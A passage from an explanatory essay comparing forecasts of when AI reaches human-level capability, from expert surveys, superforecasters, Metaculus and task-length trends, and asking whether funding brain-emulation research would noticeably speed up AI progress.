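| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI beats a top-10-percent professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes several tests, including a written Turing test and an exam | August 2028 |
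| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a robotics task | October 2032 |
| Crox's recalculation, 2025 | The updated version of Cotra's model reaches its threshold | 2030 |

Only the last of these has a brain comparison built in. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records. The website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Individuals in any of these groups may have considered the brain's computing power, but the methods don't require them to.

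The institute's dates also apply only if AI passes the test before 2100, which the panel gave an 80 percent chance. Without that condition, a typical panellist's even-odds date would be somewhat later than 2050.

AI Futures, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, instead measures progress by how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a skilled person, and how quickly that length is growing. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports the group's guess that AI will begin seriously accelerating its own development once it can handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. In early 2026 the best systems could complete tasks of nearly a working day, and AI Futures put the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, getting from 8 hours to between three weeks and three months of work would take roughly 16 to 27 months, which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. This is a simple extrapolation,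 not the group's own forecast, and it assumes that the tests measure real work, which is doubtful for tasks this long. It also estimates when AI might start speeding up its own development, which is not the same as reaching human level.

Definitions explain some of the gap between 2028 and 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years after their date for machines that outperform people at every task. The difference presumably reflects the time businesses need to adopt the machines and society needs to accept them. Changing the wording of a question about the same event can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Even so, people who use the same definition and have the same information often disagree widely.

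The survey is also old by the standards of this field. The researchers answered before most of the systems now in use existed, and the median forecast moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Metaculus is more current, but its questions are about particular tests, and a system could pass them and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

### Does brain research speed up AI?

Forecasts based on trends in machine learning could be wrong if neuroscience supplied a major new idea. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, warned that researchers working towards emulation might first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a whole brain. A developer who knew how the cortex learns could use that method long before anyone had mapped the brain's 86 billion neurons.

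The 2026 essay that put a human emulation about a year after human-level AI tried to estimate the size of this effect. In an appendix written mostly by Claude, it assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3 percent of progress in AI. Spending on the most relevant kinds of neuroscience is $1–2 billion a year, so an extra $100 million would be worth about 7 percent of a year's research:

$$0.07 \text{ years} \times 0.03 = 0.0021 \text{ years} \approx 18 \text{ hours}$$

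Other plausible values give results from about five hours to four days. The 3 percent figure is largely a guess. The essay classifies the main inventions in deep learning by how much they draw on neuroscience, and finds almost none from the past five years that do.

The essay also considers a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience makes a discovery that brings AI forward by five years. On that assumption, an extra $100 million would speed up AI by about two and a half days on average. This average can be misleading, because the money would almost certainly have no effect, with perhaps a 1 in 700 chance of bringing AI forward by five years.

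Some people who worry about the risks of advanced AI think even this kind of research is harmful. They think a complete emulation of a human would be valuable, because it would start with human values and could help make AI safe. But researchers would first have to learn to emulate parts of the brain, and AI developers would quickly use those findings. If the project then stalled, as most ambitious projects do, it would have sped up AI without producing an emulation. Flourish, a company that reportedly has $500 million in funding, already wants to find the brain's core algorithm.

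Advocates of this view accept that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but say this is because neuroscience hasn't advanced far enough to offer much. If they are right, the 3 percent can't be used to predict what would happen as emulation got closer, because the useful discoveries would come in the later stages.

The argument is strongest for research on how brains learn and much weaker for mapping their wiring, which is where most of the money in emulation would go. The fly models built by Shiu's and Lappalainen's teams, for example, contain no learning rule that AI developers could borrow. Experiments that track synapses as an animal learns would be more useful to them, and an emulation would need those experiments too.

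If Metaculus is roughly right and AI passes the harder tests in about 2032, brain research has only a few years to affect the outcome, and emulation researchers will probably spend most of them on flies and fish. If the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2050 forecast is right, neuroscientists have more than two decades to work out how the cortex learns, and past transfers from neuroscience to AI would be a poor guide to the effects of such a discovery.
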